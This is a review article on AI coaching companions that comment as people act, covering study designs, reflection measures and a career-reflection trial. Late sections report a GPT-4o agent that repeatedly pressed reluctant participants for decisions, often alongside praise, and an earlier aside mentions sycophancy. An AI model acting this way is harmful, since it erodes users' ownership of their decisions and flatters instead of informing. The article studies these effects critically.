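# AI coaching companions that comment as people act: effects on self-reflection and decisions

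## What a coaching companion does and how its influence is tested

An AI coaching companion is an AI system that comments on what a person does during a task but does not act for them. The task may be playing a video game, rehearsing a hard conversation, using unfamiliar software or planning the week. Most recent companions run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some can also follow a screen or a voice. They give running feedback, commenting after individual choices or messages rather than only at the end. Researchers want to know how these comments affect people's decisions and their reflection, meaning how they examine their own behaviour, reasons or plans.

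A coaching companion resembles an AI adviser, assistant or tutor but differs from each. Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot and asks who was right is using it as an adviser. An adviser has only that person's account and usually gives its opinion once, whereas a companion is present as the person makes choices and can respond to what they did with its earlier comments. An assistant takes over the task, such as writing a formula or moving a game piece, while a companion leaves it to the person. An algebra tutor comments on the pupil's work but can check it against an answer key, which many of the tasks companions comment on don't have. Nobody can look up the correct reply to an angry flatmate, so any comment on the reply depends on someone's idea of a good one.

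Users care whether a companion comments on a task or does it for them. Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026), in *What Can I Do for You*, had 24 people play a virtual-reality puzzle in which pushing coloured stones onto matching circles opens a door. Each person played it alone, with a companion that moved stones on command, with one that proposed a strategy and then carried it out alongside the player, and with one that solved the whole puzzle while the player watched. Average workload, on a questionnaire running from 0 to 20, fell from 7.23 alone to 5.59 with commands, 5.06 with discussion and 3.69 when the AI did everything. Ratings of the experience were 5.47 alone, 6.16 with commands, 5.89 with discussion and 2.61 when the AI did everything. Eleven players liked the discussion version best, ten preferred commands, three preferred playing alone, and none chose the version in which the AI played.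 Because that version also removed all conversation, and even the discussing companion pushed stones, the study is better evidence about losing the task to an AI than about comments alone.

### One reply, seven comments

An invented example shows the parts of a comment. Dana is playing a simulated dispute with a flatmate, Jonas, who has again left his pans in the sink. The simulation offers her several replies, and she picks a sharp one: "That's three times this week. I'm not washing your pans again." A companion could respond to her choice in any of these ways.

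| Kind of comment | What it does | What Dana might read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praise | Evaluates the person, their approach or the result positively | "You told him what happened and how often. That was clear." |
| Correction | Names a fault and usually proposes an alternative | "He now knows what you refuse to do. Tell him what you want instead." |
| Question | Asks for the person's own aims, reasons or feelings | "What were you hoping he would do when he heard that?" |
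| Challenge | Raises a doubt or counterpoint that the person had not raised | "You've counted the pans. Have you counted what he does around the flat?" |
| Perspective-taking prompt | Asks how the situation looks to someone else | "Jonas has just come off a late shift. How does this sound to him?" |
| Decision demand | Asks the person to settle on one option | "Clean pans tonight, or a rule for the whole month? Pick one before you go on." |
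| Advice | Recommends a next step, with or without a fault to fix | "Suggest that whoever cooks washes up before bed." |

The borders are soft. The challenge in the table has the form of a question, and a correction with an alternative contains advice. "Anyone would be fed up by now" is different again: it is emotional validation, which tells Dana that her feelings make sense without judging whether she acted well. It is easy to mistake for praise. (A companion that approved of whichever reply she picked would be showing sycophancy.)

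Real comments usually mix several kinds, so it is hard to tell which part had an effect. For *DIGITAL COACH*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded 72 sessions in which human experts coached novices through exercises in Excel, Blender and three other programs, then sorted the coaches' utterances by type. Direct instruction made up 31 percent, explanation 20 percent and confirmation that a step was right 17 percent. Diagnosis, the type closest to correction because it names what has gone wrong, made up 7 percent. Questions and other attempts to draw out the learner's own thinking made up another 7 percent. When six AI models produced comments for a sample of the same sessions, direct instruction rose above 45 percent for every model and explanation fell below 12 percent. Giving the models the list of coaching methods and asking them to choose the fitting one barely changed the mix. A study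 of "an AI coach" may therefore largely test the effect of instructions, unless the designers made the coach comment in other ways.

### When the companion speaks

A designer also has to decide who starts the exchange. Dana might press a button when she wants a comment, or the companion might speak unasked. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoPlay*, treat this as half of the job. Their game companion watches the same screen as the player, does not operate the controls, and has to speak before the player's next decision. In 818 recorded videos from nine games, they marked the moments that call for a comment. The moments when a comment is essential make up 7.4 percent of the playing time, so the companion should stay silent for most of a session. The median window for an essential comment is six seconds. The share of playing time is 27 percent in the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu and 0.8 percent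 in the farming game Stardew Valley.

Current models do this poorly. The best of eight general-purpose models gave sound advice with appropriate support on 14.5 percent of the questions that called for advice, and a model that Pan and colleagues trained for the purpose did so on 34.3 percent. The last stage of that training helped the model catch more of the essential moments and roughly doubled its interruptions. These results measure only the comments, since the players' questions were simulated and nobody was playing with the companion while it spoke. Designers can also limit what a companion talks about. *LeagueBot* (2026) describes a voice companion for live matches of the team game League of Legends. The companion is instructed to help players reflect on high-level decisions and stay motivated, and not to comment on mouse clicks or aim.

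The delay before a comment also matters. A comment straight after Dana's reply can change her next one. A summary at the end comes too late for that, but it can show a pattern across ten replies. Some systems provide both. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training*, physicians in Tübingen chatted with a simulated patient for 20 minutes, received feedback on their technique as they went, and afterwards saw which techniques they had neglected. Most of the supervisors interviewed for *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025) wanted immediate feedback, though some found the timing less than ideal.

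In speech training, *WSCoach* (Zhang, Janaka and colleagues, 2025) compared audio glasses that played a cue within one to two seconds of a filler word or swear word with an app that analysed the conversation afterwards. Both reduced the unwanted words, and the immediate cues appeared to work better in the long run. However, a cue that short needs no reading, unlike a paragraph about Jonas's late shift.

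### What a test needs

People who use a companion may reflect more than people who do not because they were already more reflective. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide who gets the companion. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a later difference comes from the companion or from luck. Alternatively, every participant can try every version in a varied order, as in the puzzle study by Zhang and colleagues. This compares people with themselves, but using one version may affect how they respond to the next.

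The software study lacked these safeguards. Chen and colleagues also had an AI model coach ten novices through 36 sessions, speaking every 20 seconds or when the learner asked something. Before and after each exercise, learners did a similar task alone. With human coaches, average completion rose from 33.49 to 88.24 percent, a gain of 54.75 points. With the AI coach, it rose from 13.33 to 45.00 percent, a gain of 31.67 points. Human coaching was probably better, since the gap was large and the AI tended to repeat instructions to learners who were stuck. But the researchers recruited the two sets of learners separately, the AI's learners started lower, and only the human coaches could draw on the screen. No group did the exercise without a coach, so the study can't show how much of the 31.67-point gain came from the AI's comments rather than from having done the exercise once.

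Learners also gained more where coaches offered more diagnosis (a correlation of 0.69). But human coaches diagnosed more than AI coaches and their learners gained more, so pooling the two groups could by itself produce much of the correlation.

The meaning of a result depends on the control condition, which is what the comparison group does instead. If Dana's group does better than a group with no AI, the cause could be the content of the comments or the pause they impose. A comparison with a neutral AI that acknowledges each reply without judging it would separate the two. A comparison with a written form containing the same questions would show whether the companion adds anything to them. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) used several comparison groups. All participants practised supportive conversation with simulated partners, and were randomly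 assigned to receive no feedback, two videos of under a minute each from a human coach, an AI coach, or both the videos and the AI coach. Better results with the AI coach than with no feedback would show that the coaching helps, and better results than with the videos alone would show that it helps more than they do.

A comparison can also change two things at once. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students in a psychotherapy course rated the learning value of a practice session at 5.90 out of 7 when they had AI feedback and reviewed their utterances one by one, and at 4.61 when they had no feedback and reviewed the session as a whole. That comparison alone cannot show how much, if any, of the 1.29-point gap came from the feedback.

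To compare results across different questionnaires, researchers convert them into effect sizes. The commonest is d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation of individual scores

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their average. If Dana's group averages 5.0 on a reflection scale, the control group averages 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then d is 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Studies that relate several factors at once tend to report β, a standardized coefficient that measures how far the outcome moves, usually in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one unit. That unit varies between studies, so it needs checking each time. If the predictor is having a companion, coded 0 for no and 1 for yes, a β of 0.3 means that companion users scored 0.3 standard deviations higher, much like a d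 of 0.3. If the researchers standardized the predictor as well, the same difference between two groups of equal size gives a β of about 0.15.

A study can measure a companion's influence through self-report or observed behaviour. If Dana says the comments made her think, that is self-report. Her next choice in the simulation is observed behaviour, as are the reasons she types, which researchers can code and count. The two kinds of measure can give different results. In *FaciliTrain* (2026), people practising how to lead group discussions reached similar accuracy with and without AI feedback, yet in interviews they overwhelmingly preferred to have it. Questionnaire labels can also mislead. Users of the practice system in *SocialCoach* (2026) gave "skill transferability" a high average of 4.56, but the researchers note that this reflects an intention to apply the skill, not observed transfer.

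### From the task into daily life

The strongest test would be to watch Dana use the companion and then see what she says to her real flatmate a few weeks later. A search up to December 2026 found only one study that attempted both parts. In *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a chat app for couples that held back a message when a model detected an accusation or insult. Its fuller versions also suggested a rewording and, at the press of a button, offered an interpretation of what both partners felt and needed. In the first phase, 31 people argued with their partners about real, moderately heated disagreements in 16-minute chats, with three versions of the app and with none. The median score on questions about self-reflection and perspective-taking was 5.17 out of 7 without comments and 6.00 with the warmest version, which also praised successful rewording. A warning alone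 made no reliable difference.

Fourteen of the participants then used the app for their own quarrels over four weeks. The evidence from this phase is weaker. Chan and colleagues ran no significance tests because the group was too small, and the companion was still present, so better behaviour might have lasted only as long as the pop-ups did. The evidence for spillover, an effect on what people do outside the exercise, comes from interviews, in which several participants said they had become more careful with their words in daily life.

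One study comes close to testing a companion that comments as people act, and it has a proper comparison group. In *Preventing escalation in customer service*, Shidara, Iwasaki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned twelve customer-support employees to role-plays with difficult customers or to matched role-plays on other subjects, with comments from a virtual coach after each role-play. Immediately afterwards, motivation to change was higher in the customer group by g = 1.11 (g is d corrected for small samples). Four weeks later, that group rated its own handling of customers 0.72 higher than at the start, but the comparison group had improved slightly more, leaving a difference of −0.26. With six people in each group, all these estimates are compatible with no effect. Even so, the pattern is a reason to distrust motivation measured immediately after training.

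Other studies cover half of the test. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) examines a companion that comments when computer users drift from a stated intention. The study covers three weeks of ordinary use and has no separate practice task. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a rehearsal tool for managers. Its developers acknowledge that they have not established any benefit for real conversations.

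Much of the evidence on coaching companions comes from similar uses of AI. Studies of advice chats can show how an AI's comments change people's judgments, but the AI has only the user's account of what happened. Guided journaling and planning, as in the two-week trial of a planning agent in *Having Lunch Now* (2025), prompt people to reflect on a day that the AI did not observe. Practice with feedback is the most similar, since the AI has access to each reply, but it usually trains people to meet a professional standard, which an everyday quarrel, such as one about pans, does not have.

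## How researchers measure self-reflection

Since nobody can look up the right reply to Jonas, many studies instead measure whether a companion made people reflect more. Reflecting more can mean at least four things. People may consider more factors (breadth) or think each one through further (depth). They may reach a new conclusion about themselves (insight). Or they may become more or less committed to a plan. Suppose Dana's lease is about to end and, after practising the quarrel, she writes a few lines about whether to keep living with Jonas.

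| What Dana writes | Considerations | Reasoning | Insight about herself | Commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "There's the rent, his shifts, my sleep, the pans, and what my sister thinks. I could go either way." | Many | Shallow | None | Loose |
| "I can't cook until I've washed his pans, so I eat late, so I sleep badly and I'm useless at work. I'm moving out." | One | Deep | None | Firm |
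| "I never told him it bothered me. I do that with everyone: I say nothing until I'm furious. Now I don't know about the lease." | One | Some | Clear | Loosened |

If a companion's questions led Dana to move from the text about her sleep to the list of considerations, her reflection would increase in breadth and decrease in depth. A study could report either change as its finding about reflection.

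Researchers often don't say what they mean by reflection. *The Development and Validation of the Technology-Supported Reflection Inventory* (Bentvelzen, Niess and colleagues, 2021) cites a review in which only 30 of 76 papers clearly defined it. Definitions also divide reflection into different parts. *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (2026), for instance, uses the categories of awareness, bias recognition, evidence integration, reframing and agency.

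### Scoring a passage with PROBE

PROBE is a framework for scoring what people write before they make a decision. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Before Action*, designed it to measure breadth and depth separately. A coder marks each thought in the text and assigns it to one of seven aspects:

- belief: an opinion, assumption or conviction
- awareness of difficulties: a possible obstacle or limitation
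- experience: something the person has lived through or observed
- feeling: an emotion
- intention: a plan or intended action
- insight: a past experience that the person brings to bear on the present decision
- alternative perspective: a point of view beyond the person's own

The coder then judges whether the person elaborated on each thought, for example by giving a reason. Breadth is the number of aspects that appear at least once, and depth is the percentage of thoughts the person elaborated on. Here is another invented passage from Dana, with one way of scoring it.

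| Thought | Aspect | Elaborated? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Flatmates should clean up after themselves." | Belief | No |
| "Jonas will never change." | Belief | No |
| "I dread coming home, because I can't cook until I've washed his pans." | Feeling | Yes |
| "Moving would be hard, since I'd have to find a deposit by June." | Awareness of difficulties | Yes |
| "I'll look at listings this weekend." | Intention | No |

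Four aspects appear, so breadth is 4 out of 7. Two of the five thoughts have elaboration, so depth is 40 percent. If Dana added "Jonas probably thinks I'm fussy", an alternative perspective, breadth would rise to 5 and depth would fall to 33 percent. The scores don't measure whether a thought is true or fair, so "Jonas will never change" counts as much as a belief she had good grounds for.

Tarvirdians and colleagues applied PROBE to 40 people's reflections on a big decision, such as whether to have children or move to another country. A chat agent introduced the topic and encouraged detail but otherwise stayed passive. The reflections covered between one and six aspects, averaging 3.2. Alternative perspectives and insights were the rarest aspects. About 80 percent of participants elaborated on fewer than half of their thoughts.

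The participants rated their reflections more favorably than these scores suggest, giving themselves averages of 3.9 for breadth and 4.0 for depth on five-point scales. The size of the gap is uncertain because the rating questions did not mention the seven aspects or say what would earn a 5. But several people explained their ratings by how much they had reflected on their feelings. They were apparently judging something other than the spread of their thoughts, so a companion that got people to talk about feelings might raise self-rated depth without raising PROBE's measure of depth.

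### Reflecti-Mate: two agents and two kinds of language

A companion can also use such a profile to choose its next question. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 128 adults facing a big decision, such as buying a home or leaving a job. Participants first wrote about the decision alone, then talked for at least ten turns with one of two agents, assigned at random. Both agents ran on the same language model and asked questions without giving advice. Participants did not have to reach a decision.

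The baseline agent had instructions to broaden and deepen the user's reflection and to help integrate "head, heart, and gut". The experimental agent also kept a profile. It sorted thoughts into internal (such as feelings and values), external (such as facts, constraints and other people), experiential and other, and calculated how much attention each category had received:

attention to a category = number of main thoughts + number of elaborations

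At each turn, the agent either asked about a category the user had neglected or followed up on a thought the user had not developed much. Dana's passage contains nothing from past experience, so this agent might ask what she learned from earlier flatmates.

The researchers compared the conversations using LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), software that counts words in psychological categories. Their "cognitive" measure covered words for insight, causes, discrepancies and tentativeness. The "emotional" measure covered positive and negative emotion words, and the "intuitive" measure covered past-tense verbs and words for seeing, hearing and feeling. Users of the experimental agent used less cognitive language than users of the baseline agent (d = −0.51), more emotional language (d = 0.35) and more intuitive language (d = 0.24). When users rated the agents, 72 percent of the experimental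 agent's users agreed that the questions had helped them integrate head, heart and gut, against 44 percent of the baseline agent's users. Ratings of whether the agent helped users elaborate their thoughts did not reliably differ (72 and 79 percent agreed).

These results favour the experimental agent if the aim is a balance between kinds of thought, but the baseline agent if cognitive words are taken as the sign of reflection. The questions may also account for much of the shift. The experimental agent's scripted questions were about gut feelings, emotions and past experiences, and past experiences are hard to describe without past-tense verbs. Tarvirdians and colleagues acknowledge that LIWC measures how people express themselves, which is not direct evidence of their mental processes.

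They also report that the experimental agent respected people's own styles, while the baseline agent pushed everyone towards cognitive language. This evidence is weaker because they grouped participants by their first, unaided texts, and people selected for unusually high scores tend to score closer to average the next time. Among the 24 who started with the most intuitive language, that language dropped sharply with both agents (baseline d = −1.60, experimental d = −1.86). No comparison group continued writing without an agent, and the study did not follow up on participants' decisions.

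### What each instrument misses

Questionnaires are cheap, but they measure different things. On the Self-Reflection and Insight Scale, people rate how reflective they generally are, so it is better suited to describing participants than to testing what one session changed. The scale defines self-reflection as inspecting one's thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and insight as understanding them clearly. Hanke, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested a German version with 257 psychology students in *Psychometric properties of the self-reflection and insight scale (revised)*. They found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two parts and advise against adding them into a single score.

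People use the Technology-Supported Reflection Inventory to rate a system. Its nine items include "Using the system gives me ideas on how to overcome challenges", and others cover whether the person enjoys exploring their data and discusses it with others. Bentvelzen and colleagues developed it with people who used smartwatches and tracking apps, but a companion for quarrels may have no such data to explore. To check that the scale could distinguish two designs, they showed 56 people a fitness dashboard with or without added questions and asked them to imagine being its owner, Brian. The version with questions scored 46.89 out of 63, and the plain one scored 42.00. This result supports using the scale to compare designs, the only use its developers recommend, but it does not show how much anyone reflected on their own life.

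Word counts don't rely on people rating themselves and can cover thousands of conversations, but they lose the order of events. If someone wavers for ten minutes and then decides, a count over the whole conversation will include many hedging words and many confident ones. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) preserved the order in an audit of career-reflection conversations by having each turn rated for certainty from 1 to 5. "I might move out, I really don't know" would get a 1, "I guess I'll move out, if I can find the deposit" a 3, and "I'm moving out in June" a 5.

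Human coders can follow an argument, but their results depend on the scoring rules. In *Moving Beyond Review*, Neshaei, Davis and Käser (2026) had 93 students training as medical assistants plan a reflection on an event at work. One group planned it with a conversational agent that also extracted key points for them, and the other answered the same questions in text boxes. The agent group wrote deeper and better-structured reflections, though the advantage shrank in a later test without this support. Depth was scored out of nine, including a point for mentioning a similar situation and another for keeping to one theme, neither of which would raise depth in PROBE. Two researchers checked their agreement on ten texts for depth and five for structure, and one of them then scored the rest. Agreement was high, but samples that small give little evidence of agreement on the rarer features.

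### Agreement between coders: Cohen's kappa

Some of the comments that interest researchers most are rare. In the career audit, two people coded 100 of the agent's turns for challenge (a doubt the user had not raised). The published results include agreement figures but not counts, so the following counts are a reconstruction that matches those figures.

| | Coder B: challenge | Coder B: no challenge |
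| --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A: challenge | 2 | 7 |
| Coder A: no challenge | 0 | 91 |

The coders agree on 93 of the 100 turns. That sounds excellent, but two people who hardly ever mark a challenge will agree on most turns whatever they read. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coder A marks 9 percent of the turns and coder B marks 2 percent. If both placed their marks at random, the probability that both marked a given turn would be 0.09 × 0.02 = 0.0018, and the probability that neither did would be 0.91 × 0.98 = 0.8918. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.8936.

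κ = (0.93 − 0.8936) / (1 − 0.8936) = 0.0364 / 0.1064 ≈ 0.34

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Values above about 0.6 are commonly considered substantial agreement. The reconstruction assigns all seven unmatched marks to one coder, but dividing them between the two coders changes kappa only slightly, to about 0.33.

Because kappa can be low for a rare code even when coders nearly always agree, Nepal and colleagues also report a prevalence-adjusted figure. It sets chance agreement at one half, as if the code applied to half of the turns:

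adjusted κ = 2 × 0.93 − 1 = 0.86

This adjusted figure can overstate how well the coders agreed. If coder B had marked no challenges, the coders would still have agreed on 91 turns, giving an adjusted value of 0.82 but an ordinary kappa of 0. The plain counts are more useful for judging whether the coders could recognise a challenge. At least one coder saw a challenge in nine turns, and both saw one in two of those.

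### Letting a language model do the coding

The career conversations contained 17,930 turns, too many to code by hand, so Nepal and colleagues tested four language models against the turns on which their two human coders had agreed. They decided in advance that a model would pass on a code only if its kappa against the humans came within 0.05 of the humans' kappa with each other. One mid-priced model passed on ten of the twelve codes and failed on challenge and insight, both of which require judging whether an idea came from the user or the agent. For challenge, one model reached a kappa of 0.85 and the other three scored between 0.20 and 0.39. For insight, the best model reached 0.50, close to the humans' 0.54.

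The 0.85 score for challenge is less reliable than it looks. The answer key left out the turns the humans disagreed on, which were probably the hard ones. If the reconstructed counts are roughly right, the key also contained very few challenges, so one more mistake could have lowered the score considerably. The choice of model could therefore change a study's conclusions about challenge, but it would matter little for most other codes.

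Other studies also suggest that researchers need to check each coding category separately. *Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models* (2025) compares human and AI scores of student reflections, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. For understanding of concepts, agreement was 0.56 among human graders and 0.31 between the graders and the AI. For the quality of reflection questions, it was 0.68 among graders and 0.49 with the AI. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a statistical test of whether a model can replace human coders. Models often failed it, with results varying by dataset and by what they had to judge.

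A later version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), tests whether a mixed panel of people and a model agrees about as well as an all-human panel, and often needs only around 100 items. It can't detect errors that the model shares with the people. If the human coders and the model both label Dana's "Fine, whatever" as acceptance, the model passes even if she was furious.

### When more reflection is not better

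Suppose Dana writes about the pans every night for a week. She covers her feelings, her past flatmates, Jonas's point of view and the cost of moving, and gives reasons for all of it. She would score high on PROBE, yet she may be going over the same grievance and feeling worse each time, which psychologists call rumination. The questionnaire described in *Frogs' Legs Versus Roast Beef* distinguishes rumination, motivated by a sense of threat, loss or injustice, from reflection, motivated by curiosity. A coder who has only the text may not be able to tell which one Dana was doing.

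In the survey by Hanke and colleagues, students who reported more self-reflection also tended to ruminate more (a correlation of 0.22), while those who reported more insight tended to ruminate less (−0.31). These correlations are modest and don't show that self-reflection causes rumination, but they make it risky to count a rise in self-reflection as a benefit unless insight rises too. In *Technology which Makes You Think*, Loerakker, Niess and Woźniak (2024) responded to this risk with a scale that separately measures how much a technology supports self-reflection and insight.

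People can also weigh options for too long. Each further consideration can raise a breadth score, even if it is irrelevant to the choice. In the career trial, people who talked with the agent ended slightly less committed to their plans, and more doubtful, than people who answered nearly the same questions in a form. Whether that is harmful depends on the plan. Doubt could help Dana if she had decided in anger to move out, but it would be less welcome if she had chosen well and had to sign by Friday.

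More careful thinking may also leave the decision unchanged. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) studied cognitive reflection, the tendency to override a tempting first answer, which is different from self-reflection. They gave 473 adults two written dilemmas. In one, a restaurant booked for a birthday dinner had praise from professional critics but alarming customer reviews. People who did better on four trick questions were more likely to say they would phone the restaurant or check official records, and they expressed more worry, but their scores did not predict what they decided. A study that recorded only the final choice would have missed these differences in how people reached it.

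## Questions and pressure to decide

A companion's question can make Dana pause before her next reply to Jonas and also leave her less sure of her decision. Studies have found signs of both effects, but the evidence that questions make people pause is stronger.

Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues (2024), in *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!*, tested the pause with 30 people who ordered three-course meals by voice, choosing between two dishes for each course. Participants thought they were talking to an automated assistant called Food Genie, but a researcher selected its replies. Everyone ordered three times. In one round, Genie took the order without comment. In another, it said straight after a choice that the dish was high in cholesterol and asked whether the person wanted to reconsider. In the remaining round, it waited until the order was complete before offering feedback.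 Everyone accepted, and Genie then told them that a dish was high in salt and asked the same question.

Both kinds of comment led people to listen to the options again and reconsider them more often than when Genie made no comment. People also took about 0.7 seconds longer to answer after the unasked comment. It is less clear whether the comments changed what people ordered. Dubiel and colleagues report in their introduction that people changed their orders more with comments, but write in their results that the unasked comment did not change what people selected. People were no more satisfied with their orders after a comment, and if anything slightly less.

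They also rated the unrequested comment one point less appropriate than no comment on an 11-point scale. The requested comment scored 0.73 points lower than no comment, but that difference could be due to chance. Nobody preferred the unrequested version. One participant reacted, "Who are you to be telling me that?" Another felt guilty about ignoring the advice because Genie sounded like a real person.

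The study's design limits what can be concluded from these results. The order without comments always came first, so some of the difference may come from growing used to the system. The requested comment also came later in the order than the unasked one, so any difference between them could be due to timing as well as permission. And a person who asks for the options again after hearing "Would you like to reconsider?" may only be accepting the invitation.

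Questions may still prompt more reflection than answers do. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), Park and Kulkarni found that people reflected more on their thinking with an assistant that asked guiding questions than with one that focused on giving answers. But neither experiment shows whether people later feel settled about their decisions, which matters more when choosing a career than when choosing a dinner.

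### The career-reflection trial

Serena Soh and colleagues ran a randomized trial of career reflection twice in 2025 to find out whether AI conversations could help people aged 18 to 30 find and pursue a fitting career. The first study recruited 165 students from universities and community colleges. The second recruited 277 people through an online panel, matched to the US census on age, gender and ethnicity, and 224 of them completed it.

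Participants first filled in a questionnaire and then a short survey on each of four ordinary days. The reflection programme took up the next four days:

1. Choose a career goal that fits one's interests, values and skills.
2. Pick one obstacle and a strategy against it.
3. Turn the strategy into three steps with dates.
4. Imagine one's future self and the people who could help.

Half of the participants did these activities by talking with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The others answered nearly the same questions in a written form. Everyone completed another short survey after each activity, a questionnaire at the end and a follow-up a month later. In the larger study, both groups wrote similar amounts, about 1,400 words for the typical participant.

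Both formats showed benefits in the daily surveys, but by the end of the larger study, the agent's users were slightly less settled than the people who had used the form.

| Outcome in the larger study | Difference for agent users (β) |
| --- | --- |
| Thinking existing plans through (exploration in depth) | −.08 |
| Feeling that one's commitments are one's own | −.07 |
| Committing to a career | −.07 |
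| Making commitments in general | −.05 |
| Career doubt | .04 |
| Career flexibility | .06 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −.08 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | .13 |

These differences are small. A β of −.08 means a gap of at most about 0.16 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers coded the two groups. Doubt was also an exploratory outcome that the researchers had not registered in advance.

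Not every change in the table is a loss. A 22-year-old who stays flexible and looks at more careers may be better off than one who commits early. But the programme was meant to help people explore and then commit, and a form that costs almost nothing to run was slightly better at helping them commit.

### What the agent did in 17,930 turns

To find out why, Nepal and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the trial's, audited all 687 sessions from both studies, which involved 185 people. They coded each of the agent's turns for nine moves: open questions, closed questions, restating, praise or reassurance, challenge, advice, managing the task, stacking several questions together, and decision demands, meaning demands for one goal, obstacle, strategy or step. They also coded whether each participant turn was exploring, committing, describing a barrier, revising a plan or giving a minimal reply,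 and rated how certain it sounded from 1 to 5.

The certainty rating comes from research on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that encourages people to state their own reasons for changing. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* describes a system for scoring the strength of such statements, from wanting to cut back on marijuana to swearing never to use it again. These statements help predict who will change.

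In the larger study, participants' average certainty rose from 4.11 in the first turn of a session to 4.32 in the last. Nepal and colleagues had expected the opposite, that conversations would open decisions up without closing them. Decisions that the agent had demanded sounded about as firm (4.31) as those that people volunteered (4.35).

When participants in the larger study declined to decide, however, the agent almost always asked again. Participants received an average of 10.1 decision demands each. Of the 1,145 demands they answered, 15.3 percent got a reply that was not a decision, such as "I don't know" or a mixture of the options. In one exchange, the agent asked whether a participant would rather seek advice or apply for jobs broadly. When the participant wanted to do both, the agent said that this made sense and asked which one they would realistically try first. The participant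 guessed that they would ask for advice first, maybe next week.

Fifty-five percent of these repeated demands produced a commitment. These were the weakest commitments in the conversations, with an average certainty of 3.82. One exchange in nine ended with the person describing obstacles or frustration.

### Did the pressure cause the doubt?

Nepal and colleagues consider decision pressure the best-supported explanation for the extra doubt, though not a proven cause. Their case rests on five claims:

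1. The agent pressed people to decide more than the form did.
2. People hold a decision less firmly when someone has pressed them into it.
3. The people whom the agent pressed most ended most doubtful.
4. The pressing caused their doubt.
5. This explains why agent users ended less settled than people who used the form.

The agent very likely applied more pressure than the form. The form had one prompt for each decision and accepted any answer. The agent repeated its demand 175 times in the larger study, and 45 percent of all its demands came with praise or reassurance in the same turn, often about one of the options. One participant wrote afterwards, "For this study I had to choose one direction." But the agent repeated itself only about 1.4 times per person, so most of the 10.1 demands per person were first requests, which the form also included.

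The weak commitments after a repeated demand are poor evidence that pressure weakens a decision, because someone who answers "both" or "I don't know" was probably less sure than other people before the agent asked again. The audit can't show what would have happened if the agent had waited, because the agent hardly ever did.

Self-determination theory gives the claim some support. It holds that people pursue a choice more willingly when they feel it is their own. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* applies this to counselling and points out that controlling forces, such as guilt, can also produce a statement of commitment. So a person who says "I'll ask for advice next week" could be saying it to satisfy the agent. But asking for a plan isn't necessarily harmful. *Developing a brief motivational intervention for young adults admitted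 with alcohol intoxication* cites a study in which people with good plans for changing their drinking tended to have better outcomes, regardless of how ready they had been to change beforehand.

The link between demands and doubt comes from 107 participants in the larger study. Among people of the same age and gender who started with the same level of doubt, those who received one standard deviation more demands ended about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubtful (β = .25, 95% CI .14 to .36). The researchers tested 32 associations between conversations and final outcomes, and only this one remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It also held after they controlled for time spent, messages written and sessions completed. Excluding the planning day, which had the most demands, reduced β to .13.

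However, the association with doubt was weaker for repeated demands, which should have created the most pressure (β = .12, not statistically significant). Repeats were rare, so this estimate is imprecise, but it gives no sign that asking again does more harm than asking once. The number of demands on a given day did not predict how people felt that evening, and the total number did not predict any outcome a month later.

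The harder problem is that nobody assigned the demands at random, so they may not have caused the doubt. Suppose two people begin the programme with equal doubt scores. One finds a goal on the first day. The other discovers while talking that none of her plans appeals to her, so she gives vague answers, receives more demands and ends in doubt, as she would have without the demands. Controlling for doubt at the start does not remove this possibility, because her indecision only emerged during the conversations. Nepal and colleagues estimate that a hidden factor could explain the whole association only if it were linked to both demands and doubt by a risk ratio of about 2.6, roughly meaning that it made each 2.6 times as likely. A weak influence could not do this, but indecision might, because it can lead directly to both.

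Other checks added no clear support for the finding. In the student study, the association was .10 among 51 people and not significant. That agent made fewer than half as many demands per person (4.8), so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the finding. Before opening the final survey data, the researchers also predicted that people who received more demands would list more career options as still open and feel more torn by other people's advice. Demands had almost no association with the number of open options (β = .01). Their association with feeling torn was in the predicted direction but not significant (β = .12).

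Even if the demands did cause doubt, they would not explain why agent users in the trial made slightly fewer commitments than people who used the form. Among agent users, more demands went with slightly more commitment-making (β = .13 before correction). Decision pressure may therefore have contributed to the doubt, while something else about the conversations may have led people to make fewer commitments. An experiment could test whether decision pressure causes doubt by randomly assigning people to an agent that accepts "I don't know" or to one that asks again.

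### Answering to someone

Soh and colleagues had proposed a different explanation. People who write alone may feel that their conclusions are their own, whereas people who talk with an agent may feel accountable to it. Decades of research show that people respond socially to computers that converse, for instance by being polite to them. With a form, no one is waiting for a reply or will be offended by a half-empty box. On this account, even an agent that never repeated a demand could reduce people's sense of ownership, the feeling that a choice is their own.

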